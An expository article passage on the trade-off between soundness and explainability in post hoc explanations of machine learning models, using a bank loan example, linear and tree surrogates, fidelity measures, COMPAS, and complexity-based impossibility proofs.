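# The trade-off between soundness and explainability in explanations of machine learning models

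## What do soundness and explainability mean, and why do they conflict?

Many machine learning models are too large for anyone to read, so the people who build them, check them or are affected by their results rely on explanations of what a model does or why it produced a given output. *Soundness* is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model, including the causes it lists. *Explainability* is how easily a person can read and use the explanation. They conflict because an explanation that matches the model everywhere is usually as hard to read as the model, and making it simple enough to read usually makes it differ from the model.

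A bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of whether past borrowers repaid, along with each one's income, debts, missed payments and several dozen other facts, called features. A training program uses these records to produce a model, which is a function f that takes an applicant's features, x, and returns a score, f(x), from 0 to 1. The bank lends if the score is 0.6 or above. In this example, the model consists of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of questions such as "income below 30,000?", and the score is the average of their outputs. Someone with the model file and enough time could calculate a score by hand, but nobody could look over tens of thousands of branches and see why one applicant got 0.41. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated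 for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The loan model is too complicated to comprehend, so it would be a black box even if the bank published it.

### Kinds of explanation

The bank could have used a model that people can read directly, such as a four-line points table. Nobody can read its 500-tree model, so the bank needs a *post hoc* explanation, one produced after training.

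A *global* explanation is meant to hold for all applicants. For example, it might describe how much scores rise with income and fall with missed payments. A *local* explanation is meant to hold for one applicant, or for people much like that applicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a local question and adds that answers to it do not lead to an understanding of the whole system.

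Explanations also differ in form. A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to copy the outputs of the complex one. It is a function, g, so the bank can enter an applicant's features and compare the surrogate's score with the complex model's. An *attribution* is a list of scores for the features, for instance −0.20 for missed payments and −0.12 for income. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that such a list is not enough on its own to predict an output from an input. Surrogates are therefore much easier to check, which is one reason so much of the measurement in this field concerns them.

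### True of the model, or only matching it

For Mucsányi and colleagues, a sound explanation must "identify the true cause for an event". The event is the model's output, so soundness doesn't depend on facts about the outside world. If the bank tells an applicant that it rejected the application because of a short employment history, but f doesn't use employment history, the explanation is unsound, even if loan officers find it sensible.

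Causes are hard to observe, so researchers mostly measure something narrower. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's on stated inputs. For a surrogate that outputs numbers, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

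The numerator adds up the squared gaps between the model's and the surrogate's scores for the applicants tested. The denominator adds up the squared distances of the model's scores from their own average, f̄. Suppose the model gives four applicants 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the surrogate gives them 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The numerator is then 0.02, the denominator is 0.20, and R² is 0.90. A perfect copy would get 1, a surrogate that gave everybody the average would get 0, and a worse one would get a negative value. Even with an R² of 0.90, the surrogate turns down the third applicant, to whom the bank lends.

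R² here measures how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's, not how closely they match real outcomes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against a neural network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78. The surrogate described the network's outputs fairly well, but it was a worse guide to what drives medical costs than the linear model trained without the network.

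A small average error can also hide errors on the inputs that matter to the reader. Someone who reads that low income and two missed payments explain a refusal will apply this to other people with both. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that a local surrogate's error can be small on average across a neighbourhood of inputs while the explanation is wrong on exactly the inputs that match the features it selects. In the paper's experiments, a very small average error reliably indicated that the explanation was not wrong on those inputs, but only for explanations built under an extra constraint that the paper calls anchoring.

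The more serious gap between fidelity and soundness is that an explanation can reproduce a model's scores without identifying what causes them. Suppose the loan model uses income but not postcode, and that rich and poor people in the city live in different areas, so postcode closely tracks income. A surrogate built on postcode could then copy the scores very well. An applicant who believed it might move house to improve their score, but the score would not change.

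Rudin gives a real example in COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to mimic a system that makes no explicit use of it. Rudin says only that COMPAS may well not use race explicitly. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those terms seem a fair description of what fidelity on ordinary inputs can support. To separate the effects of income and postcode, the bank would have to test applicants who are rare in its records, such as high earners in poor postcodes, or change one feature while holding the other fixed.

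### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

An explanation can also fall short by leaving things out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of how people come to understand a music recommender, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished omissions from false statements. They defined *soundness* as "nothing but the truth", the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system, and *completeness* as "the whole truth", the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. Papers on attribution sometimes use "completeness" for an unrelated requirement that the scores add up to a particular total, for which "adding-up property" is a clearer name.

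"Your missed payments lowered your score" may be perfectly sound, but it is very incomplete. A single rule meant to reproduce every decision the bank makes ("income above 40,000 gets the loan") covers every applicant but is false for many of them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives technical examples of both problems. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, because it describes a different model, while explaining a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most telling ones makes the explanation less complete.

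The difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one can be small, and it is often a matter of wording. "These ten features moved your score the most" can be true, but "Your score depends on these ten features" is false if another 9,990 also have some effect. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an explanation that claims less can be brief without being false.

### What counts as readable

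Explainability depends on who is reading and why. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a widely used method for fitting local surrogates, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) suggest that machine learning practitioners may cope with small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), while laypeople would prefer a few weighted features. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a fairly short list on which every item would change the outcome. The scientist may accept a long list with some false leads to avoid missing anything.

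Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it demands, which is hard to express in a formula. They observe that the formulas in the literature are various measures of size. Each of these common substitutes for mental effort leaves something out.

- The number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. This ignores what the weights attach to. Three weights on income, debt and missed payments are readable, but three weights on columns of numbers that some other network produced are not. Mucsányi and colleagues also warn that one can take a weight directly as a feature's importance only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale.
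- The depth of a decision tree, meaning the largest number of questions it puts to any one applicant. A tree of depth 10 asks each applicant at most ten questions, which is tolerable, but it can have 1,024 end points, and an auditor who wants the whole picture has to read them all.
- The number of rules. A rule may contain one condition or nine. In an ordered list, moreover, the twelfth rule applies only to applicants whom the first eleven did not catch, so nobody can understand it alone.
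- The length of a text. "You did not meet our lending criteria" is short because it is empty.

Calling one explanation "simpler" than another nearly always means that it is smaller by one of these counts. Rudin suggests a rough limit of seven items, give or take two, based on a psychological finding about how many things people can handle at once, but stresses that sparsity helps only in some domains.

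### The trade-off

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues describe the conflict using two extremes. The original network, used as its own explanation, is sound by definition but gives a human reader no insight. A single linear formula with few terms, used in place of the network on all inputs, is very easy to read but cannot be sound. According to the textbook, practical methods fall between these extremes by making some part of the model linear, since people naturally grasp a sum of a few features. These methods can approximate the full model on a small part of the input space, or a few of its layers for inputs in general. Mucsányi and colleagues write that a faithful linear approximation of the full model on all inputs is impossible. They conclude that no method is perfect by design, and that only tests can show whether a given explanation serves its user.

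The argument is informal, and it holds only if the function itself is complicated. A long program can compute a simple function. If the bank's 500 trees gave every applicant the same score as a three-line rule, the rule would be a perfect, readable copy of the model. In Rudin's version of the argument, an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. The conflict therefore arises only when the model has no small equivalent, and how often that is true of models in real use is an empirical question.

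Measuring both soundness and explainability lets us plot the trade-off as a curve. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses the two kinds of measure that Ribeiro and colleagues made standard: how badly a candidate explanation approximates f on some region of inputs, and how complex the explanation is, such as the number of rules it contains. Good explanations keep both low. The invented figures below show what the trade-off could look like for the loan model.

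| Explanation of the loan model | Size (weights or end points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tree with one question, about income | 2 | 0.40 |
| B. Linear formula, 5 features | 5 | 0.61 |
| C. Linear formula, 20 features | 20 | 0.68 |
| D. Small tree | 16 | 0.77 |
| E. Large tree | 200 | 0.94 |
| F. The model itself | 30,000 | 1.00 |

Explanation C can be ruled out because D is both smaller and closer to the model. The remaining five form the *frontier*, where any explanation that matches the model more closely is also larger. Which of them is best depends on the reader. The table counts one weight as equal in size to one end point, but this is a convention, and an auditor who finds formulas easier than trees might put C back. The last column measures only fidelity, so even E's 0.94 could be due to postcode.

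The curve slopes upward because a reader who will accept up to twenty weights will also accept five, so the best formula with at most twenty copies the model at least as well as the best with at most five. Real methods don't always find the best formula, though. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features allowed, for models that assign several labels to each input. The fidelity of its own method, FLEX, rose steadily and reached between 0.964 and 0.995 (1 is perfect) on four datasets when every feature was used. Some competing methods peaked early, so allowing a longer explanation produced a less faithful one. The comparison favours FLEX, because the paper scored it on the same instances it was fitted to and scored the others on new ones.

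Other researchers search for the frontier and let the user choose among the explanations on it. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) takes this approach ("Pareto-optimal" describes a point on a frontier). To make the search manageable, it replaces the guarantee that no better explanation exists anywhere with a weaker, local guarantee.

### The other trade-off, between accuracy and interpretability

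A better-known dispute is about which model to choose. Before settling on f, the bank has to ask whether a four-line points table would predict repayment as well as 500 trees do. This is a question about accuracy, which is how well a model matches the world. The trade-off between soundness and explainability arises later, when f is fixed and somebody asks what it does.

Mucsányi and colleagues regard the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as inherent, because requiring an interpretable model leaves fewer models to choose from. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan records. The best model in the smaller set can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it may be equally accurate. Rudin is stricter than Mucsányi and colleagues about soundness, holding that explanations of black boxes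 "must be wrong", and this is a large part of Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead.

### Where the names came from

Mucsányi and colleagues trace the field to a 2016 programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Rudin dates it to at least the early 1990s, which fits the record better because Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting decision trees from trained neural networks in 1995. DARPA's announcement helped to popularise the accuracy dispute with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin complains that the chart was not based on any data.

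Soundness and completeness come from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if everything it can derive is true and complete if it can derive every truth. Kulesza and colleagues applied both terms to explanations in 2013. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues titled a section of the LIME paper "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off" and noted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. "Soundness-explainability trade-off" is the textbook's name for much the same conflict, but the textbook's definition of soundness also requires the right causes.

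Researchers have never agreed on how to use these terms. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides fidelity into soundness and completeness, divides interpretability into clarity and parsimony, and defines explainability as requiring both fidelity and interpretability. Under these definitions, an unsound explanation does not make a system explainable, and the conflict is between soundness and interpretability, which are both part of explainability.

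## What is lost when a whole model is replaced by one linear formula?

A linear formula multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results. With few features, it is one of the smallest explanations a reader can get, and anyone who has used a points table can use it. A *global linear surrogate* is a linear formula meant to hold for all inputs. The bank would take four steps to make one for its 500-tree loan model.

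1. Collect a sample of inputs, such as 10,000 past applications.
2. Run the model on each application and record its score, f(x). Whether the applicant went on to repay plays no part.
3. Find the weights that make the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and the model as small as possible. This is the method of least squares:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_d} \sum_i \left(f(x_i) - w_0 - w_1x_{i1} - \dots - w_dx_{id}\right)^2$$

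4. Calculate R² against the model's scores on fresh applications.

The choice of inputs in step 1 affects where the formula fits best. Past applications make it fit common kinds of applicant best, while an evenly spaced grid gives combinations of features that no applicant has the same weight as real ones. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) used a grid for a toy example in *Understanding surrogate explanations* but advised against grids in general.

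### Curvature

Suppose a model has one feature and computes f(x) = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its formula is x − 1/6. The model's outputs have a variance of 4/45 and the line's have a variance of 1/12, so R², the share of the variance that the line reproduces, is (1/12) ÷ (4/45) = 15/16, or about 0.94.

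The line is a worse surrogate than it looks. Its slope is 1 everywhere, while the model's slope rises from 0 at the left end to 2 at the right. At x = 0.05, a small increase in x raises the model's output by only a tenth of what the line predicts. Below x = 1/6 the line gives negative outputs, which the model never does.

If the inputs are instead spread between −1 and 1, the output falls until x reaches 0 and then rises again. The two halves cancel, so the covariance is 0, the best line is flat at a height of 1/3, and R² is 0. A reader would conclude from the zero weight that x has no effect, although the output depends only on x. Only the sample of inputs has changed, so a surrogate's weights and R² describe a model on a particular set of inputs.

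A weight can also have the wrong sign for a large group of inputs. The best line for x² on inputs from −1 to 2 has a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.625, yet the output falls as x rises for the third of inputs below zero. Poyiadzi and colleagues found this in a neural network that sorted points into two classes. The weight on one feature was positive when they fitted a linear surrogate over a wide region, but negative when they fitted it over smaller regions around a chosen point.

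One way to recover the curve is to cut the range from −1 to 1 into k equal pieces and fit a separate line to each. On a piece of width h, the best line for x² has an average squared error of h⁴/180. Each piece is 2/k wide, so the error is 4/(45k⁴). Dividing by the total variance of 4/45 gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{k^4}$$

Each piece needs a slope and an intercept, and the reader also needs to know where one piece ends and the next begins.

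| Pieces (k) | Numbers to read | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.996 |

These four explanations trade size against fidelity. Each extra piece raises R², but by less than the one before, and R² never reaches 1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes choosing among such surrogates as minimising a fidelity term plus λ times a measure of size, so a larger λ penalises complexity more heavily. A reader who requires each extra piece to add at least 0.1 to R² would stop at two pieces, and one who requires only 0.01 would stop at three.

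ProPublica's regression assumed that COMPAS scores change with age in a straight line, which may have affected its finding that the scores depend on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked at the lowest scores at each age, reasoning that these belonged to people with no criminal history and so showed the effect of age alone. The decline in these scores slowed with age, from 0.056 a year up to about 33, to 0.032 a year from there to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

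A straight line fitted to such a curve tends to be too low for the youngest defendants. Black defendants in the data, which came from one Florida county, were younger on average than white defendants, so a race term in the regression could partly compensate for the missing curve. After subtracting the curved age effect, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of their best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for. They acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify this, since COMPAS is secret and the researchers lacked many of its 137 inputs. Two representatives of the company that owns COMPAS published a commentary on the paper, and Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice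 Risk Scoring* (2020).

A linear formula cannot show readers that a feature's effect rises and falls. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) describes a study using a neural network trained to predict demand for rental bikes, which peaks in the morning and evening rush hours. Some participants saw a linear surrogate with two features, hour and temperature. They finished the study's questions fastest, in about five minutes on average, but all of them described demand as rising with the hour, and none noticed the peaks. Other participants, who saw a separate curve for each of five features, took about twelve minutes, and 42% of them described higher demand at rush hour. The groups were tiny, at about six and twelve people, but the linear group could hardly have done better, since a single weight on "hour" cannot represent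 two peaks.

### Interactions

Two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For instance, extra debt might lower the loan score a lot for applicants with low incomes but hardly at all for those with high incomes. The simplest example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂.

Suppose a model outputs the product x₁x₂, and both features are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. The best linear formula gives each feature a weight of zero and has an R² of 0, even though the two features together determine the output completely. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it by just as much when x₂ is negative, so its average effect is zero. Replacing the straight lines with curves doesn't help, because at any value of x₁ the output still averages zero over x₂. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on a larger artificial function that included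 this product. They then tried several methods that explain a model as a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, and the product left no visible trace in any of the explanations.

A linear formula fits better when both features are between 0 and 1. The best one is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, with an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. Its error at any point is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), which reaches 1/4 in size at the corners. When x₂ is 0, the formula's output rises by 0.5 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, but the model's output stays at 0, so an applicant who worked to raise x₁ would gain nothing.

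Cutting the inputs into regions works here too, but the number of regions can grow very quickly. A grid with k pieces per feature has k^d boxes for d features, so four pieces per feature make 16 boxes for two features and 1,048,576 for ten. The bank needs the full grid because the features interact. If the model were a sum of one curve per feature, the bank could cut up each feature on its own, and ten features would need just 40 pieces.

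Practical algorithms avoid the full grid by cutting only where a cut helps. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies decision trees that use a separate linear formula in each region. One test used data from the function x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, plus a little noise, with all three features between −1 and 1. The product term accounts for 3/20 of the function's variance, so a single linear formula would have an R² of about 0.85 and would not show the interaction. Over 100 runs of an algorithm called SLIM, the average R² was 0.965 for surrogates with about two regions, 0.9965 with about 12, and 0.9995 with about 16.

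Sixteen regions with four numbers each make 64 numbers, not counting the cuts, while the original function has only three terms. The explanation is this long largely because of the kinds of terms it is allowed to use. A surrogate that could include products would be short and nearly exact, but nobody knows in advance which products or other terms a trained model needs.

Some interactions can be described with fewer regions. In another test by Herbinger and colleagues, the effect of one feature changed abruptly depending on two others, and four regions were enough. Two of the four algorithms found them. The other two tended to split on the wrong feature and produced many more regions with lower fidelity. Herbinger and colleagues conclude that such trees can combine high fidelity with readability, but that readability falls very quickly as the number of regions rises.

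### How close to linear are trained models?

Eshbaugh proposes a direct measure, the *linearity score*, which is the R² of the best linear surrogate against a neural network's outputs. To check it, Eshbaugh trained a network on x·sin(x) with slight noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fit the data well, with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. Like x² between −1 and 1, x·sin(x) is symmetric about zero, so the best line is flat.

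The network that Eshbaugh trained on medical insurance costs was much closer to linear, with a score of 0.92, yet its surrogate predicted the actual costs less well than either the network or a linear model trained directly on the data. Part of this shortfall was unavoidable because the directly trained model is the best linear formula for the costs, at least on the records used to fit it. A linear surrogate therefore cannot outperform it there, even though the network did.

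The surrogate also predicted the costs less well than the directly trained model (R² of 0.67 against 0.78), but this further drop has a different cause. When least squares fits both formulas to the same records, the surrogate does worse only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The lower R² therefore suggests that the network made systematic errors that a linear formula could have corrected, and that the surrogate reproduced them, as an explanation of the network should.

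Linear formulas match some trained models much better than others. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) trained models made of many decision trees to predict how often customers in six real insurance portfolios would claim, then fitted simple surrogates to those models. The linear surrogates had R² values from 0.30 to 0.95, with an average of 0.75. Decision trees at most four questions deep averaged 0.78. On the two portfolios where the linear surrogates did worst, the small trees raised R² from 0.62 to 0.88 and from 0.30 to 0.75. Henckaerts and colleagues explain that the trees mainly capture interactions between features, while the linear formulas mainly capture the separate effect of each feature.

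Their own method keeps the linear form but divides each feature into bands, gives each band a weight and adds a few interactions. It scored 0.90 on average. For a portfolio with four features, it scored 0.99 with a formula of eleven weights and a baseline. The method recovers some of the lost curvature and interactions but makes the formula longer.

Tan and colleagues built increasingly flexible surrogates for the same neural networks, which helps to separate the two kinds of loss. The figures below measure performance against real outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about fidelity. The bike and loan figures are errors, so lower is better. The figures for the credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, measure how well the scores rank people, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

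| | Bike demand (error) | Online loans (error) | FICO credit data (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | 1.39 | 3.45 | 79.2 |
| One curve per feature | 0.98 | 2.35 | 79.4 |
| Curves plus interactions between pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 79.4 |
| The neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 79.4 |

How much is lost when a linear formula replaces a model depends on the model and has to be measured each time. On the bike data, curves and interactions each make a large difference. On the loan data, curves account for most of the improvement. The linear surrogate of the FICO network ranks people almost as well as the network does, so a more complicated surrogate could add little.

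### Rare inputs

R² adds up squared errors over all the inputs tested, so errors of a given size in one region lower it in proportion to how many inputs fall there. Suppose 2% of the bank's applicants have been bankrupt, and a surrogate's score is wrong by 0.3 for every one of them. These errors add 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 to the average squared error. If the model's scores have a variance of 0.04, this lowers R² by 0.045. The bank could report an R² of 0.95 for a formula that is badly wrong about every bankrupt applicant. Least squares will leave these errors in place if correcting them would add more squared error among the other 98% than it removes.

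Eshbaugh looked for differences of this kind in Californian house prices, training the network and its linear surrogate only on the middle 80% of the income range, then testing them on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but only 0.289 at the bottom. Eshbaugh takes this to mean that the network is highly nonlinear for low incomes.

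Another possible reason is that R² compares the surrogate's errors with how much the network's outputs vary within the group, so it can fall just because the outputs vary less. The errors in predicting actual prices give this some support, since the surrogate's error exceeded the network's by 0.128 in the low-income group and by 0.199 in the middle group. Either way, someone who knew only the figure of 0.65 would expect the formula to track differences among low-income areas much better than it does.

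The overlooked inputs may belong to a particular group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often global surrogates gave the same yes-or-no answer as the original model for different groups. The surrogates were small decision trees and sums of curves, which can fit patterns that a single linear formula cannot. For a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the racial group with the lowest agreement was 13.5 percentage points below the overall figure with the sums of curves and 11.5 points below it with the tree. On three other datasets, covering income, intensive care and reoffending, the largest shortfall was 1.5 points.

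Such gaps matter most when an auditor uses a surrogate to check whether a model treats groups alike. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' average outputs by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose the loan model's scores average 0.60 for a large group and 0.50 for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. If the surrogate's scores are on average 0.01 too low for the large group and 0.09 too high for the small one, both groups average 0.59 and the difference between them disappears. With a variance of 0.04, as before, these average errors lower R² by only about 0.02.

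Reporting fidelity separately for each group or region would expose errors like these, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. The bank still has to decide which groups to check, and it can't rely on size, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that the smallest group did not always have the worst explanations. They also found that training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gaps in fidelity between groups.

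## Can it be proved that a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere?

A straight line cannot match x² exactly, but a formula with one squared term can, and it is still short. The losses described so far therefore depend on the form of the explanation. A general proof would have to cover every possible form, including those nobody has invented yet, so it needs a measure of size that doesn't rely on counting weights, rules or end points.

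The usual measure of complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. A programmer can turn a points table, a decision tree or a page of precise instructions into a program, so the same measure applies to all three. Switching to another programming language changes K(g) by at most a fixed amount, because a translator between the two languages has the same length whatever g is. However, no general procedure can calculate K(g). The length of any program that computes g is an upper bound on K(g), but a shorter program may exist.

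### The complexity gap

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to give a short proof that any explanation g simpler than the model f differs from f on at least one input (the "complexity gap theorem").

1. Suppose that g(x) = f(x) for every input x.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is no greater than K(g).
3. If g is simpler than f, meaning that K(g) is less than K(f), this is a contradiction. The two functions must therefore differ somewhere.

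The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition. It covers only explanations that are functions, not attributions, for which other researchers have proved separate impossibility results. It also concerns the length of the model's shortest equivalent, not the size of its file, so it does not rule out a short and perfect explanation of a large model that computes a simple function. Nobody knows how short the shortest equivalent of a real model is.

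The theorem guarantees only that a simple explanation gets at least one output wrong, and the error there can be tiny. Suppose the bank takes a three-line rule and adds a different random amount between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to each possible applicant's score, storing the amounts in an enormous table. Any program for the new model must contain the information in the table, so K(f) is huge. Yet the three-line rule still gives every score to within 0.0001, and almost anyone would accept it as an explanation.

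### Too few short descriptions

Most functions have no short exact explanation, and this can be proved by counting. Suppose a model uses five yes/no features to give a yes/no answer. There are 32 possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2³² possible functions, or about 4.3 billion. There are only about 2.1 million descriptions of at most 20 bits, and each describes at most one function, so they cover at most about 1 function in 2,048. For all the others, every explanation of 20 bits or fewer is wrong on at least one input, whatever language it uses.

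A counting argument can also show how wrong short explanations are. Rao considers a function chosen at random from all the yes/no functions of n yes/no features. Any given explanation will agree with this function on about half of the inputs, and the chance that it agrees on more than three-quarters is at most e to the power −2ⁿ/8. Adding up this chance over all explanations below a certain length shows that, almost certainly, none of them agrees on more than three-quarters of the inputs. With 20 features, the argument covers every explanation of up to about 189,000 bits, or roughly 27,000 characters of plain text.

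Rao states the result for much longer explanations, almost as long as a full table of the function's answers, but it cannot hold at that length. An explanation three-quarters as long as the table could list three-quarters of the answers and give the more common of the remaining answers for every other input. It would be wrong on at most an eighth of all inputs.

However, trained models are not random functions. If the loan model used 40 yes/no features, a full table of its decisions would take about 1.1 trillion bits, while the model's file might take 16 million. The file describes the same function as the table but is nearly 70,000 times shorter. The model therefore belongs to the tiny minority of functions with short descriptions, and a counting argument cannot show that it lacks an even shorter one.

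### How quickly the error can fall

Rao defines an error function that describes the whole trade-off for a model f:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{g:\,K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

ε_f(k) is the smallest error that any explanation g of at most k bits can achieve for the model f. The error 𝓔 can be either the largest gap between f and g on any input or the average gap over the inputs that occur. Plotting ε_f(k) against k gives the frontier, with size measured by program length. The curve never rises, and it reaches zero by k = K(f).

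If 𝓔 is the largest gap, the error stays above zero until k reaches K(f). Rao claims the same for the average gap, but the claim fails when a model is complicated only on inputs that never occur. Suppose the loan model contains complicated rules for applicants under 18, whom the bank never considers. An explanation that ignores these rules is shorter than the model and has an average error of zero.

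To estimate how long an explanation must be, Rao assumes that the model is *Lipschitz*: moving an input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L times r, for some fixed number L. With d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, Rao proves that

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

Here κ_f(δ) is the smallest number of bits that keeps the error within δ on every input, and the O means "at most, up to a constant factor" for a given number of features.

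The explanation behind this formula is a grid. It cuts each feature into m pieces and gives every input in a box the model's output at the box's centre. No input is more than √d/(2m) from the centre of its box, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). If L is 1 and the reader allows an error of 0.1, two features need eight pieces each, or 64 boxes, and ten features need 16 pieces each, or about 1.1 trillion boxes.

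The length of the explanation thus grows exponentially with the number of features, d. For a fixed d, it grows polynomially as the allowed error shrinks, with d as the exponent. Halving the allowed error therefore multiplies the number of boxes by about four with two features and by about a thousand with ten.

These figures are upper limits, and many Lipschitz functions can be described in far fewer bits. For example, a model that gives every applicant 0.5 satisfies the condition for any L and can be described in one line. Rao also gives a lower limit, intended to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but it fails for this constant model. Even where the lower limit holds, the number of bits it requires grows only in proportion to d.

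Counting gives a better lower limit, at least for some functions. Cutting each of ten features into four pieces makes 1,048,576 boxes. A function can have a bump 1/8 high in the middle of each box, pointing either up or down, and every pattern of these bumps is a Lipschitz function with L equal to 1. Any two patterns differ by 1/4 at the centre of some box, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 patterns, so nearly all of them need an explanation of about a million bits. Some smooth functions are therefore this hard to explain, but the argument gives no reason to think that trained models resemble them.

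Real inputs may also make the task easier. Rao shows that if they occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, the dimension of that part replaces d in the exponent. In Rao's example, a model has 1,000 features but its inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so ten replaces 1,000. As the trillion boxes above show, an exponent of ten can still be far too much for a reader.

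Two of Rao's other results are weaker than they look. Rao proves that, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous one did. This is always true once the error has reached zero, and the theorem does not show that the pattern starts any earlier. Rao also claims that explaining a model in a ball around one input takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the ball's radius. A single number is enough if the ball is so small that the output hardly changes within it. For larger balls, the proof assumes that a program can return the right value in each small region without storing those values, which is not possible in general.

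### Exact explanations of long outputs

A result by Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, takes account of how well the model performs, and it covers chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are partly random. They prove that these four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, meaning that the right output typically has no short description, even for someone who knows the input.
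- The AI performs well, meaning that it gives the right output a high probability.
- People can interpret the explanation. The proof uses only one requirement for this, that the explanation is short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any precision.

The proof rests on an inequality. For an input x, an output y and a completely faithful explanation of ℓ bits,

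$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \;\ge\; C(y\mid x) + c$$

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives y in response to x, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, and c is the same constant for every AI, input and output. The explanation only has to describe the AI's behaviour on input x. An explanation that covers all inputs must be at least as long, up to a constant.

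The proof uses a two-part message to send y to a receiver who already has x. The first part is the explanation, which takes ℓ bits plus a few more to mark where it ends. From the explanation, the receiver calculates how likely the AI is to give each possible output. The second part is y, written in a code that gives likely outputs short code words. A standard method makes the code word for y about −log₂Q(y|x) bits long. Together with fixed decoding instructions, the two parts form a program that prints y from x. No such program can be shorter than C(y|x), so the combined length of the two parts cannot be much less than C(y|x).

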